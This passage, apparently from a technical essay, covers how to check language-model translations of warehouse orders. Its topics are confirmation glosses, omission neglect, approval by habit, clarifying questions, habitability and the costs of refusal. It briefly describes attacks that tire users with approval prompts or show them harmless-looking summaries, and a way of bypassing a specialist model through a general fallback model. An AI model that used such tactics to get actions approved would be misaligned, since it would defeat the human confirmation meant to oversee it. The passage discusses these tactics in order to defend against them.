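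There can be infinitely many consistent mappings, but Khani and colleagues proved that comparing two suitably chosen random ones is as good as checking them all, with probability 1. Their translator produced the complete formal expression for 59% of the geography questions and made no mistakes on those it answered.

The proof assumes that at least one of the mappings the translator can learn is correct for all sentences. It also assumes that the training pairs are correct. If a pair drops an "unless" condition, the translator may learn that the word means nothing. Khani and colleagues' method can allow for a limited number of such errors, but the translator then answers fewer questions. Machine-written rewordings would therefore need careful checking before training.

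#### Mistakes that use only known words

The rule still lets some wrong orders through. "Move 12 red crates from bay 3 to bay 1" has the same parts as the correct order, so the lexicon has to link "from bay 1" as a whole to the starting bay. This is easy when people write "from" and "to". Longer sentences need a parser to work out which words belong together, and PRECISE's results on air travel show how much the translation then depends on the parser.

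The list of words to ignore also needs care. Minock and Everling's list for geography questions included "on", which adds little meaning in "cities on the Ohio River" but can't be ignored in "turn on the heater". Words such as "not", "only", "if" and "or" should never be on the list for a system that takes actions.

Even with a perfect parser and a careful list, a user may not mean a word the way the lexicon defines it. *Flash-Fusion* describes its guarantee as "grounding, not intent", because linking every concept to real data doesn't ensure that the links match what the user meant. If the warehouse staff start using "red crates" for crates with a red recall sticker, "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3" will pass every check here and the wrong crates will be moved.

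## Asking the user to confirm

The worker who typed a message knows what it meant, so the system can ask before anything moves. Confirmation has four steps:

1. The translator writes a canonical sentence, and the scope check accepts it.
2. The system restates the sentence in plain words. This restatement is the gloss.
3. The user accepts or refuses the gloss.
4. The specialist runs only if the user accepts.

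Wu's design has the same confirmation step between its language model and its fixed core. The other checks compare a translation with the user's words or with other translations, but a user can compare it with what they want. Confirmation can therefore also catch a mistake in the message itself, such as "bay 1" typed for "bay 2".

### Who writes the gloss

The warehouse's canonical sentences are already plain English, so the question to the user can be the sentence itself with a question mark. Developers would first have to turn AlphaGeometry's notation into English, either by writing fixed rules or by using a language model.

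Fixed rules always give the same gloss for the same sentence, and developers can test them in advance. Above all, two different commands should never share a gloss. If g(s) is the gloss of canonical sentence s, then

g(s₁) = g(s₂) only if s₁ = s₂.

A gloss that left out the starting bay would break this rule. "Move 12 red crates to bay 3?" could mean any of seven orders, and the worker's approval would not show which one was right. A program can generate all 112,000 glosses and check them for duplicates.

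A model's description of a command may read more naturally, but it can misstate the command, and the system may then do something the user didn't approve. *BenchPress* (2025) tested descriptions of database queries by having a language model rebuild each query from its description alone. Descriptions written by unaided people or by an ordinary language model lost details or slightly changed the meaning more often than those written by people using BenchPress, a tool that suggests wording to annotators.

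Some systems use both methods. SQLsynth, the tool described in *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025), explains queries with rules and uses a language model when the rules don't cover a query. The model then rewords the explanations to make them more fluent, which can introduce errors into explanations that the rules got right.

A model that writes glosses should not have access to the user's message. Otherwise it might copy "unless the forklift is out" into the gloss when the order itself has no such condition.

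### The DidYouMean experiment

*Did You Mean...?* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023) tests confirmation with a translator that turns requests to a digital assistant into short programs. The system, DidYouMean, runs a program immediately if the translator's confidence is high. If it is low, the system shows the user a gloss, which restates the program in ordinary language, and asks whether it matches the request. A language model writes several glosses from the program and the previous turn of the conversation, and DidYouMean shows the one from which the translator is most likely to reproduce the program.

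The test used 100 programs with confidence scores below 0.6. Three paid crowd workers judged whether each gloss matched the original request, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 79 of the 100, and the majority accepted 68.

| System | Programs run | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Refuse if confidence is below 0.40 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Ask for confirmation | 68 | 31 | 37 |
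| Ask, then translate the accepted gloss | 68 | 40 | 28 |

The threshold prevented 76% of the wrong programs, but it also refused 17 of the 33 correct ones. With confirmation alone, the judges accepted 31 of the correct programs, but they also accepted 37 of the 67 wrong ones, more than twice as many as the threshold let through.

In the last row, the translator runs again on the accepted gloss instead of the user's own words. This can help because the gloss has no typing errors or unusual phrasing. But the program that runs may differ from the one whose gloss the user approved, which is a risk when actions are hard to reverse. Translating again would not help with the warehouse, where the gloss is already canonical.

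These error rates do not represent ordinary use, because Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme deliberately chose low-confidence programs to get enough mistakes, taking ten from each of ten equal bands of confidence. Most requests to a good translator would score higher, and DidYouMean would run many of those without asking for confirmation. The judges were also reading other people's requests, whereas real users know what they meant but may be in more of a hurry.

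The judges' acceptance rates are more useful than the totals. If warehouse workers accepted orders at the same rates, 31/33 of the right ones and 37/67 of the wrong ones, adding the gate to the earlier 1,000 requests would reduce right actions from 855 to about 803 and wrong actions from 125 to about 69. The risk would fall from 12.8% to 7.9%.

#### Choosing from a list

A system can also show several glosses and let the user pick one. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme tried this with another 100 requests, this time from the whole range of confidence scores. Annotators saw glosses of up to ten of the most likely programs and could rewrite the request if none was right. They rewrote 7 requests and picked a gloss for the other 93. The translator's first choice was right for 54 of those 93 and wrong for 39. The annotators corrected 5 of the wrong choices and replaced 4 of the right ones with wrong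 ones, a net gain of one.

Many of the bad choices were between glosses that looked like paraphrases of each other but stood for different programs. The model had obscured the difference, so the annotators had no basis for choosing between them. Small differences between programs are common. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), 58 of the 304 wrong queries from a system based on GPT-4 were a single-word edit away from the right one.

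A list should highlight where its options differ. For example, "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3" and "move 12 red crates from bay 3 to bay 1" are easy to confuse at a glance, even though neither is misleading.

### Making an omission visible

Confirmation works best when the mistake appears in the system's restatement of the request. If a worker types "hold 12 red crates in bay 1 for the bay 3 team" and the system replies "Move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3?", the worker can see that the verb is wrong. The worker could also spot a wrong number or item.

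The forklift message produces the same gloss, but this time everything in it is correct, so the worker has to notice the missing condition. Psychologists call the failure to notice missing information omission neglect. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) describes it as surprisingly difficult to overcome. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, also concludes that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

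*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites conflicting evidence from an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only a quarter to a third of each. A worker who typed the condition a few seconds earlier might catch more.

Language models are clearly worse at detecting omissions than additions or changes. The same paper tested eight ways of using a model to judge clinical notes. Given a flawed note and its correct version, the judges ranked them correctly 79–94% of the time when something had been added or changed, but only 50–63% of the time when something was missing. Guessing would give 50%. A model that compares the gloss with the worker's message may therefore miss the condition too.

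Another method first listed the facts in the doctor's conversation with the patient, then checked the note for each one. It flagged 20.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the complete ones. That detection rate is still low, but a medical consultation contains dozens of facts, while a warehouse message contains only a few.

The warehouse system can do something similar with the rule that every content word must correspond to part of the order. When the rule finds unexplained words, the system can show the phrase that contains them:

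> Move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3?
> Left out: "unless the forklift is out"

The confirmation request now states what was left out, so the worker doesn't have to notice it. If the forklift is there, the worker can approve the order. If not, they can cancel it. The rule alone would have rejected the message, even though someone on the warehouse floor could settle the question by looking.

*Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* uses a language model for this matching. The model links each step of the explanation to words in the question, and SQLsynth, the paper's tool, marks the remaining words as possibly irrelevant to the query. A language model handles more varied wording than a fixed lexicon, but it might wrongly link "unless" to part of the order, which would hide the problem.

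A gloss can also mark what the translator added. For "top up bay 3 with red crates from bay 1", it could read "Move 10 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3? You did not give a number." If the translator has access to the stock records, the gloss could also show the effect of an order. If a worker asks to move "all 12 red crates" from bay 1 when it holds 30, adding "18 will remain in bay 1" would show the worker that 12 is not all of them.

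### Approval by habit

None of this helps if people approve the gloss without reading it. The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming assistant that can ask permission before it runs a command, and its users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do programming work, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

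Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers were not risking their own files. Computer commands are also harder to read than warehouse orders. Even so, the decline within a session is a bad sign for any system that asks the user to confirm every action.

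The table applies the different detection rates to the 125 wrong orders in the warehouse example.

| Basis for the estimate | Wrong orders caught | Wrong orders that still run |
|---|---|---|
| DidYouMean's judges | 45% | 69 |
| All of Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 108 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 119 |

The DidYouMean judges may have done better because reading glosses was their only task. A warehouse worker is also trying to get crates moved, so the lower rates seem more realistic if the system asks about every order.

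Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. Others turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about coding agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on their files.

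Attackers could exploit the habit too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire users with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries. A gloss written by fixed rules is safer here, because no message can make the rules produce a false description of an order.

Anthropic found that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual commands. Plans may be wrong more often, or give people more to disagree about. But not everyone reads the plan first. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people review AI-written drafts that came with a plan. Four started with the plan, five with the draft, and three used the plan only for reference.

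In a larger experiment with 214 people, Ghosh and colleagues had some participants answer questions about the plan before judging it. Those asked about its hidden assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those asked what would happen if a step changed. But they did not do clearly better than people who were asked no questions, so extra questions do not reliably prevent careless approval.

In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with an agent on multi-step tasks. Confirming along the way instead of only at the end cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. A worker who submits a list of ten orders might prefer to catch a mistake in the second order before the system has prepared the other eight.

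For single orders, the warehouse system could ask only when the gloss shows an omission or an added value, or when the action would be hard to reverse. Workers would see fewer prompts and have a reason to read each one, but orders with other mistakes would run without confirmation. DidYouMean similarly asks only when confidence is low, so it would run the shortened forklift order at once if the translator were confident in it.

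### When a question works better

When the system knows that a detail is missing, a clarifying question such as "How many crates?" is better than a confirmation such as "Move 10 red crates?" A worker can approve the confirmation without reading it, or might accept the suggested number out of convenience, but has to read the clarifying question to answer it.

People who use their own words often need to be asked for clarification. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, studied healthcare professionals searching hospital records. The system asked for clarification after 24.8% of the questions they wrote themselves, compared with 1.8% of prepared ones. Of 42 clarification exchanges, 36 needed only one round. Most concerned medical or record-keeping details, such as which patients to include in a count.

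Fourteen physicians rated the usability of Lee and colleagues' system at 85.9 out of 100, compared with 68.2 for a version that could not ask questions. These ratings reflect the physicians' opinions of the systems, so they are weak evidence that the answers were right. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) found in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* that people's positive remarks while working did not reliably predict a correct answer. In their study, ten people who checked and edited machine-written queries got 46% of the tasks right, while ten who wrote their own got 64%. With groups this small, the gap could be due to chance.

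Asking about everything would waste people's time. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) proposes asking about a choice only if it changes the result. The system tries possible queries and looks for two that differ in a single choice and give different answers. The policies were tested on 120 simulated sales tasks, each run with 16 possible combinations of meaning and data corrections, and compared as follows.

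| Policy | Wrong answers in 1,920 runs | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 580 | 0 |
| Ask about every choice | 0 | 4, of which 79% were irrelevant |
| Ask only when a choice matters | 0 | about 0.8 |

In the warehouse, "top up bay 3" might mean "bring 10 crates" or "fill it up to 20". If the bay already holds 10, both readings produce the same order, so the system doesn't need to ask. It can compare the two readings using their canonical sentences, without moving anything.

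The perfect scores depend on simulated users always answering truthfully and on the candidates including the right meaning. None of the candidates for the forklift message has the right meaning, so comparing them would never prompt a question about the forklift. The system needs the list of unexplained words to detect that it should ask one.

Clarifying questions can also make people check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people reviewed an AI assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement.

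| Measure | Without questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People were most likely to miss a fault in the part of the decision they had just discussed. They accepted 60% of recommendations with such a fault, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. As an example of a fault elsewhere, someone might say they want to install a lock themselves and be offered one they can install, but with delivery in two weeks when they need it within one.

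A warehouse worker who has just answered "Which bay should they come from?" may likewise see the right bay in the gloss and approve the order without noticing that the number of crates is wrong. Developers who add questions should therefore measure again how many wrong orders workers catch, because the rate may differ from the one they measured without questions.

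## What refusal costs the people who use the system

Every safeguard described so far refuses some requests that the system could have handled. PRECISE refused between 3% and 22.5% of students' questions, FOL-Proof's gate left about three quarters of the ProofWriter questions unanswered, and DidYouMean's judges rejected 2 of 33 correct programs. A worker whose order is refused still has crates to move, so the harm from a refusal depends on what the worker does next.

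### Staying inside the language

William Watt, who wrote small English grammars for computers at the US National Bureau of Standards, introduced the idea of habitability in 1968. In a habitable language, people can express themselves "without straying over the language's boundaries into unallowed sentences". According to *Designing habitable dialogues for speech-based interaction with computers* (Hone and Baber, 2001), Watt's minimum was a system that accepts one sentence for each meaning a user might want to express. A fully habitable system would accept every paraphrase, which no real system does. The bare warehouse scope check does not meet even that minimum, because workers want to set conditions and no canonical sentence contains a condition.

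A system can restrict its users at several levels.

| Level | What the system restricts | A message that the bare scope check refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What people can ask for | "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3 unless the forklift is out" |
| Syntax | How they can arrange a sentence | "from bay 1 to bay 3 move 12 red crates" |
| Words | Which words they can use | "shift 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3" |

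The logical gap restricts meaning, and the language gap restricts syntax and words. For spoken systems, Hone and Baber add a dialogue level, where a valid phrase comes at the wrong point in the conversation, and a recognition level, where the software misrecognizes the user's words.

In *A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars* (1965), Watt had already explained why people stray from the wording a system accepts. An American archaeologist who meets a French colleague who speaks a little English will try a simple sentence, find that it works, and go on to similar ones until one fails. Computer users extrapolate in the same way. If a system accepts "Is a neuron here?", they will assume it also accepts "Is there a neuron here?" Watt thought people would do this less in a programming language, where they know they are making up unfamiliar expressions, but he knew of no experiment that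 had tested this.

If Watt was right, canonical sentences that look like English have a drawback, because users are more likely to improvise on them. Few people would vary "eqangle b a b c c b c a", but a worker who has seen "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3" might well try "move all the red crates to bay 3".

With a translator, more of users' guesses about what the system will understand succeed, which may encourage bolder guesses. In *Natural language interfaces to databases*, Copestake and Sparck Jones (1990) warn that an interface that forces every question into a database query can appear to have wide coverage but still be difficult to use, because users can't easily tell what its limits are. For example, a worker who has successfully typed "shift a dozen" can reasonably expect "unless the forklift is out" to work too.

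### The vocabulary problem

A system may reject a request it could carry out because it doesn't recognise the user's words. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time. A designer is also one person choosing a word, so a system that accepts only the designer's term for each object would fail on 80–90% of first attempts.

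*Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) gives more detail from the same research. For computer commands, agreement between two people ranged from 7% to 18%. To remove a file, people might try "delete", "erase", "kill", "omit" or "trash". Allowing 20 synonyms for a command raised the figure only to about 80%. Synonyms also overlap. In a program with 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time.

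Whole sentences vary even more. Brennan mentions a group of linguists who listed 7,000 ways to ask a database about programmers who work for department managers, using only common words and syntax.

Language models can handle most of these synonyms, so a modern translator should rarely fail just because a word is new to it. But one word can still have several meanings. "Clear bay 1" could mean moving the stock out, throwing away the rubbish or opening the bay for deliveries. If the translator accepts "clear" as a synonym for "move", it will refuse fewer in-scope requests, but it will also order more stock moves when the user meant something else.

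### Experiments with restricted languages

Showing people the accepted words does not always stop them from using others. Hone and Baber tested this with a cash machine that 22 people operated by voice. The machine accepted 14 words and short phrases, and the screen always showed the ones that would work at that point. The participants had also spoken every phrase at least three times beforehand to train the speech recognizer. Even so, 15 of the 22 said something the machine did not accept.

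Some of these errors were small, such as adding "pounds" to an amount. Others happened because people were thinking about their next goal. For example, four participants asked for "cash" while the screen showed another service and offered only "quit" and "service", which led back to the main menu.

In a second study, 30 people tried to complete four tasks with a telephone banking system. Half heard a spoken menu, such as "balance, statement, others", and half heard an open question, "which service do you require?"

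| Measure | Spoken menu | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Words and phrases accepted | 10 | 27 |
| Tasks completed, on average | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| "I always knew what to say" (1 = strongly agree, 7 = strongly disagree) | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| "I would use this system" (same scale) | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The open version accepted almost three times as many phrases, but people completed fewer than half as many tasks with it. Accepting more sentences therefore doesn't always make a system more habitable, because people also need to know what they can say. On average, neither the open group nor the menu group wanted to use their system, and the difference in willingness between them could have been due to chance.

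Speech recognition was poor at the time and caused about half of the rejections in the open version, so the completion rates are of little use for judging typed messages today. Hone and Baber also suggest that spoken menus guide people better than on-screen menus, but that comparison is weaker because the two studies used different people, tasks and recognizers.

In *Do We Need Natural Language?*, Mu and Sarkar (2019) tested a stricter limit on typed language. Sixteen students and recent graduates played a game in which they told a computer how to rearrange coloured blocks. The computer started with no knowledge of language. After every instruction, the player scrolled through possible interpretations to find the right one, and the computer learned from that choice. Eight players could write anything, and the other eight could use only 11 words, such as "add", "remove", "red" and "leftmost".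 If they used any other word, the game rejected the instruction and displayed the permitted words.

| Measure | 11 words | Any words | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (0–100) | 48.8 | 72.5 | yes |
| Players' rating of their own performance (0–100) | 66.9 | 39.4 | yes |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 54.4 | 75.6 | borderline |
| Frustration (0–100) | 49.4 | 52.5 | no |
| Interpretations scrolled past per instruction | 7.6 | 12.9 | no |

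The players with 11 words reported less effort and felt more successful, and the rejections did not make them noticeably more frustrated. However, they rated their own performance. The objective measure, scrolling, also favored them, but with eight people in each group the difference could be due to chance.

The result may not extend far beyond the game. The computer was learning each player's language from scratch, so consistent wording helped it directly, whereas a pretrained translator has already been trained on many wordings. Mu and Sarkar limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks with a finite set of actions, and consider it more relevant to text than to speech. The 11 words could also express everything the game required (no player needed "unless", for example), so the experiment restricted words and syntax but not meaning. It still suggests that people can tolerate a narrow language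 if they are told exactly what the system accepts and can do their whole task in that language.

### How sure the system should be before it acts

A developer who knows what refusals and mistakes cost can work out how confident the system should be. Let w be the cost of a wrong action, r the cost of a refusal, and p the probability that the translation is right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)w, and refusing costs r. The system should therefore act when

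(1 − p)w < r, or p > 1 − r/w.

If a wrong order wastes 20 minutes and a refusal wastes one, w is 20r and the system should act only when p is above 0.95. If a wrong order is only twice as bad as a refusal, the threshold is 0.5. A threshold close to 1 makes sense only when refusals do almost no harm compared with mistakes.

The table applies these costs to the 1,000 warehouse requests, using the earlier results for the input gate and for the language-model judge at its ProofWriter rates. In the table, every refusal costs r, including refusals of out-of-scope requests.

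| System | Right actions | Wrong actions | Refusals | Total cost if w = 2r | Total cost if w = 20r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 855 | 125 | 20 | 270r | 2,520r |
| Input gate | 812 | 51 | 137 | 239r | 1,157r |
| Judge | 685 | 3 | 312 | 318r | 372r |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000r | 1,000r |

When mistakes do little harm, the gate is the best choice, and the judge does worse than having no gate. When a mistake is 20 times as harmful as a refusal, the judge is best by a wide margin. The gated system is then worse than one that refuses everything, because only 94.1% of its actions are right and it would need 95% to break even.

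The threshold can also vary from order to order. Suppose a refusal costs $5 of somebody's time and a mistaken payment can't be recovered. The system should be 95% sure before it pays $100 and 99.95% sure before it pays $10,000. A developer would need thousands of labelled examples to establish that the system is right 99.95% of the time when it reports that level of confidence.

#### Penalties in benchmarks

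Test designers can build the same trade-off into a score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.95, the penalty is 19 points. This matches the warehouse rule when w = 20r, because compared with a refusal, a right action saves r and a wrong one loses 19r.

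*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) scores systems that turn questions into database queries. A system gets 1 point for a correct query or for refusing a question that the database can't answer. It gets 0 for refusing an answerable question and loses c points for any wrong query. With c = 10, answering is worthwhile only if the query has more than about a 91% chance of being right.

Half of the test questions were unanswerable, so a system that refused everything would score 50% whatever the penalty. Lee and colleagues tested 14 systems on four sets of questions, and with a penalty of c = 10, only 2 of the 56 scores were above 50%. One came from a system that wrote a single correct query and refused every other question in the set. The other, 51.4% on questions about flights, came from a system that answered 9% of the answerable questions correctly and refused about 90% of them. Without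 its checks, the same query writer had answered 81.5% correctly.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would score higher, but refusals would still earn generous credit under the scoring. Lee and colleagues call a system deployable if it scores above zero, so a system that never answers would qualify, even though it would be of no use to anyone. The score for refusing everything depends on the mix of questions. For the warehouse, where 10% of requests are out of scope, it would be 10%, compared with 39% for the gated system.

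### What "please rephrase" costs

The value of r depends partly on how often people have to try again. If the system accepts each wording of an in-scope request with probability a, and the tries are independent, people need 1/a tries on average. With a = 0.75, that is 1.33 tries, and 98% of people succeed within three, so retrying is a small nuisance when the order is typed.

But people with out-of-scope requests also get the message "please rephrase". No wording can give them what they want, and each attempt is another chance of a false acceptance. If that chance is 5% per try, the probability of at least one false acceptance in five tries is

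1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

A test that counts single messages would measure a rate of 5%, but 23% of the people who persisted this long would get an order they hadn't asked for.

The gated warehouse system refuses 45 in-scope requests and 92 out-of-scope ones. If everyone who was refused tries once more, these second attempts are riskier than first ones, even if the gate and translator have the same error rates as before.

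| Requests | Share out of scope | Actions | Wrong actions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First try | 10% | 863 | 51 | 5.9% |
| Second try | 67% | 50 | 9.5 | 19% |

Most people with in-scope requests succeed the first time and leave, so two thirds of those who try again want something the system can't do. A developer should therefore require more confidence before accepting a second attempt and, after one or two refusals, offer people something other than another chance to rephrase.

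Real attempts aren't independent, and the average can be far higher than 1.33. *Capturing and Answering Questions Posed to a Knowledge-Based System* (Clark, Chaw and colleagues, 2007) describes a test of a system that answered school science questions written in simplified English. Six users, two for each subject, had six hours of training and then used the system for a week. They averaged 6.3 attempts per question in physics, 6.6 in chemistry and 1.5 in biology before getting a satisfactory answer or giving up. The biology questions were mostly simple ones, such as requests for definitions.

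The users' main difficulty was finding a wording that led to an answer, often by trial and error. They rarely broke the grammar rules. For one chemistry question, they tried "soluble", "dissolve", "solution" and "insoluble" before "solubility" worked. About a third of the failures that Clark and colleagues examined occurred because the system lacked the necessary knowledge. Rewording those questions could not have helped, but the users had no way to know that.

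Refusals can also lead people to change the wrong thing. When Hone and Baber's telephone system failed to recognize a valid phrase, the best response was to repeat it. People repeated it in 17 of 35 cases and said something different in the other 18. On 12 occasions, the system failed to recognize a valid request for a service, and the person then answered the same question with a type of account, which could not work.

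A warehouse worker who gets "please rephrase" in reply to the forklift message may delete the condition and plan to check on the forklift in person. If the worker then forgets, the crates move when they shouldn't. The order passes every check and the log records a success, because the system carried out the second message exactly.

### Making refusals cheaper

#### Saying what the system can do

*Revisiting Habitability in Conversational Systems* (Kocaballi, Coiera and Berkovsky, 2020) recommends telling users which level caused a failure. The system can suggest another word for an unknown one, or rephrasing for an unfamiliar construction. If the problem is the meaning, it should discourage further attempts. In the example above, the message "Orders can't include conditions" could prevent four of the five attempts, reducing the chance of a false acceptance from 23% to 5%.

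The software has to diagnose the failure correctly, which is difficult. The rule that matches every word to part of the order can detect that "unless" has no match, but it can't determine whether "unless" is a new word for something the grammar can express. If the system reports an unknown word, the worker may try "except when" instead. Developers can write specific messages for common words such as "if", "hold" and "tomorrow", but they can't anticipate every unsupported request.

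Clear instructions help, but some people don't follow them. Hone and Baber cite a telephone service where only 54.5% of replies to the question "will you accept this call?" were a plain "yes" or "no". Telling people to say one of those words raised the figure to 80.5%. Clark and colleagues' system had 106 advice messages, but its physics and chemistry users still needed about six attempts per question. Instructions also work best for small grammars. The warehouse can display its one pattern above the text box, but a list of several thousand patterns would be little use.

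#### Menus and completion

A menu built from the grammar prevents people from writing sentences the system can't accept. Thompson, Pazandak and Tennant (2005) describe LingoLogic, which lets people build a command from left to right out of options the system understands. This resembles constrained decoding, except that a person, rather than a language model, chooses each word.

With a menu, a worker would choose "move", then a number, an item, a starting bay and a destination. The menu offers no way to add a condition after "bay 3", so the worker can see that the system can't accept "unless the forklift is out". A constrained translator would silently drop that condition. A menu also avoids translation errors, although the worker can still choose the wrong bay.

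People give up the freedom to use their own words. A worker can easily find "red crates" in a menu of 20 items, but with 20,000 they have to search, and their search terms may not match the menu's. Spoken menus are slower still, and Hone and Baber cite advice to offer at most four options at a time. Menus are also unsafe for a forklift driver to tap through and don't help with orders that customers have already sent by email.

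For the warehouse's single pattern, a form with four fields would probably work better than any translator. Copestake and Sparck Jones reached a similar conclusion about databases that support only a limited range of queries, where a menu also makes the limits more obvious. A translator is more useful when the grammar is too large for menus, or when people need to speak or send messages from elsewhere.

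#### Teaching the format by example

People tend to pick up a system's vocabulary without being taught it. Brennan describes experiments in which users asked a database for details about people, while researchers secretly controlled the replies. If a user typed "college", the system might ask, "by college, do you mean school?", or it might answer the question using the word "school".

| How the system introduced its word | Users who adopted it, text | Users who adopted it, speech |
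|---|---|---|
| Asked about the difference | 94% | 88% |
| Used its own word in the answer | 37% | 58% |

Asking is more effective but takes an extra turn. Using the system's own word takes no extra time, and a gloss already does this. Workers see an example of canonical form each time they read "Move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3?" Brennan therefore recommends that systems use only words that they also accept. The effect weakens with time. Users of the text system adopted its word 72% of the time when they mentioned the same thing again immediately, and 59% after a delay.

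Examples of accepted sentences don't show people what the system will refuse. Going by Watt's account of extrapolation, they may even encourage people to guess at new sentences. A few examples of what the system can't do would help, such as "The system can't hold crates or wait for a condition." Formal training takes much more time, and Clark and colleagues' users still had to make repeated attempts after six hours of it. It suits staff who use a system every day better than customers who use it once.

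#### Handing the request to someone else

A person can handle both gaps. A supervisor who receives the forklift message can look for the forklift, and one who receives "top up bay 3" can ask how many crates the worker wants. But this takes staff time and makes the worker wait. At two minutes each, the gated system's 137 refusals per 1,000 requests would take about four and a half hours. The night shift may not have anyone available to handle them.

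Passing refused requests to a general language model is quicker, but if that model could act on them, the system would no longer be limited to the 112,000 permitted orders. The general model would also receive the messages that were hardest to match to a permitted order. Anyone could then bypass the specialist model by writing a message that fails its checks.

A general model that cannot take actions is a safer fallback. It could answer the question about tomorrow's night shift, explain why the system refused a request, or suggest canonical sentences for the worker to choose from. Its suggestions still need the same checks as any other translation.

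#### Adding refused requests to the generator

Refused messages also show developers what to add. If the system refuses "pop 12 red crates over from bay 1 to bay 3", they only need to add that wording to the translator. Gomez, Lochbaum and Landauer (1990) found in two experiments that giving each item in a search system many more names markedly improved people's success. Watt planned to improve his grammars similarly, by observing where people's wording fell outside them. The drawback of adding wordings is ambiguity, because words such as "clear" can have several meanings.

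Adding a meaning takes more work. Suppose developers extend the generator with an optional ending, "unless the [vehicle] is out", for five vehicles. Each existing sentence then has six versions, so the language grows from 112,000 to 672,000 sentences. The developers have to retrain and test the specialist, and give it reliable information about where the vehicles are. A scope check derived from the generator's rules would update automatically. However, the worst harm a single message could cause may increase, because the system can do more.

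The log of refusals doesn't show everything people need. It omits forklift messages that the translator accepted after dropping the condition, so developers should also review a sample of accepted messages. It also omits requests that people have stopped making. In Hone and Baber's second study, people made 19 further attempts after a badly structured phrase failed, and 9 of these were requests for a different service, apparently because people had given up on the first. Warehouse workers who give up might phone a colleague or move the crates themselves, and the developers would learn this only by asking them.
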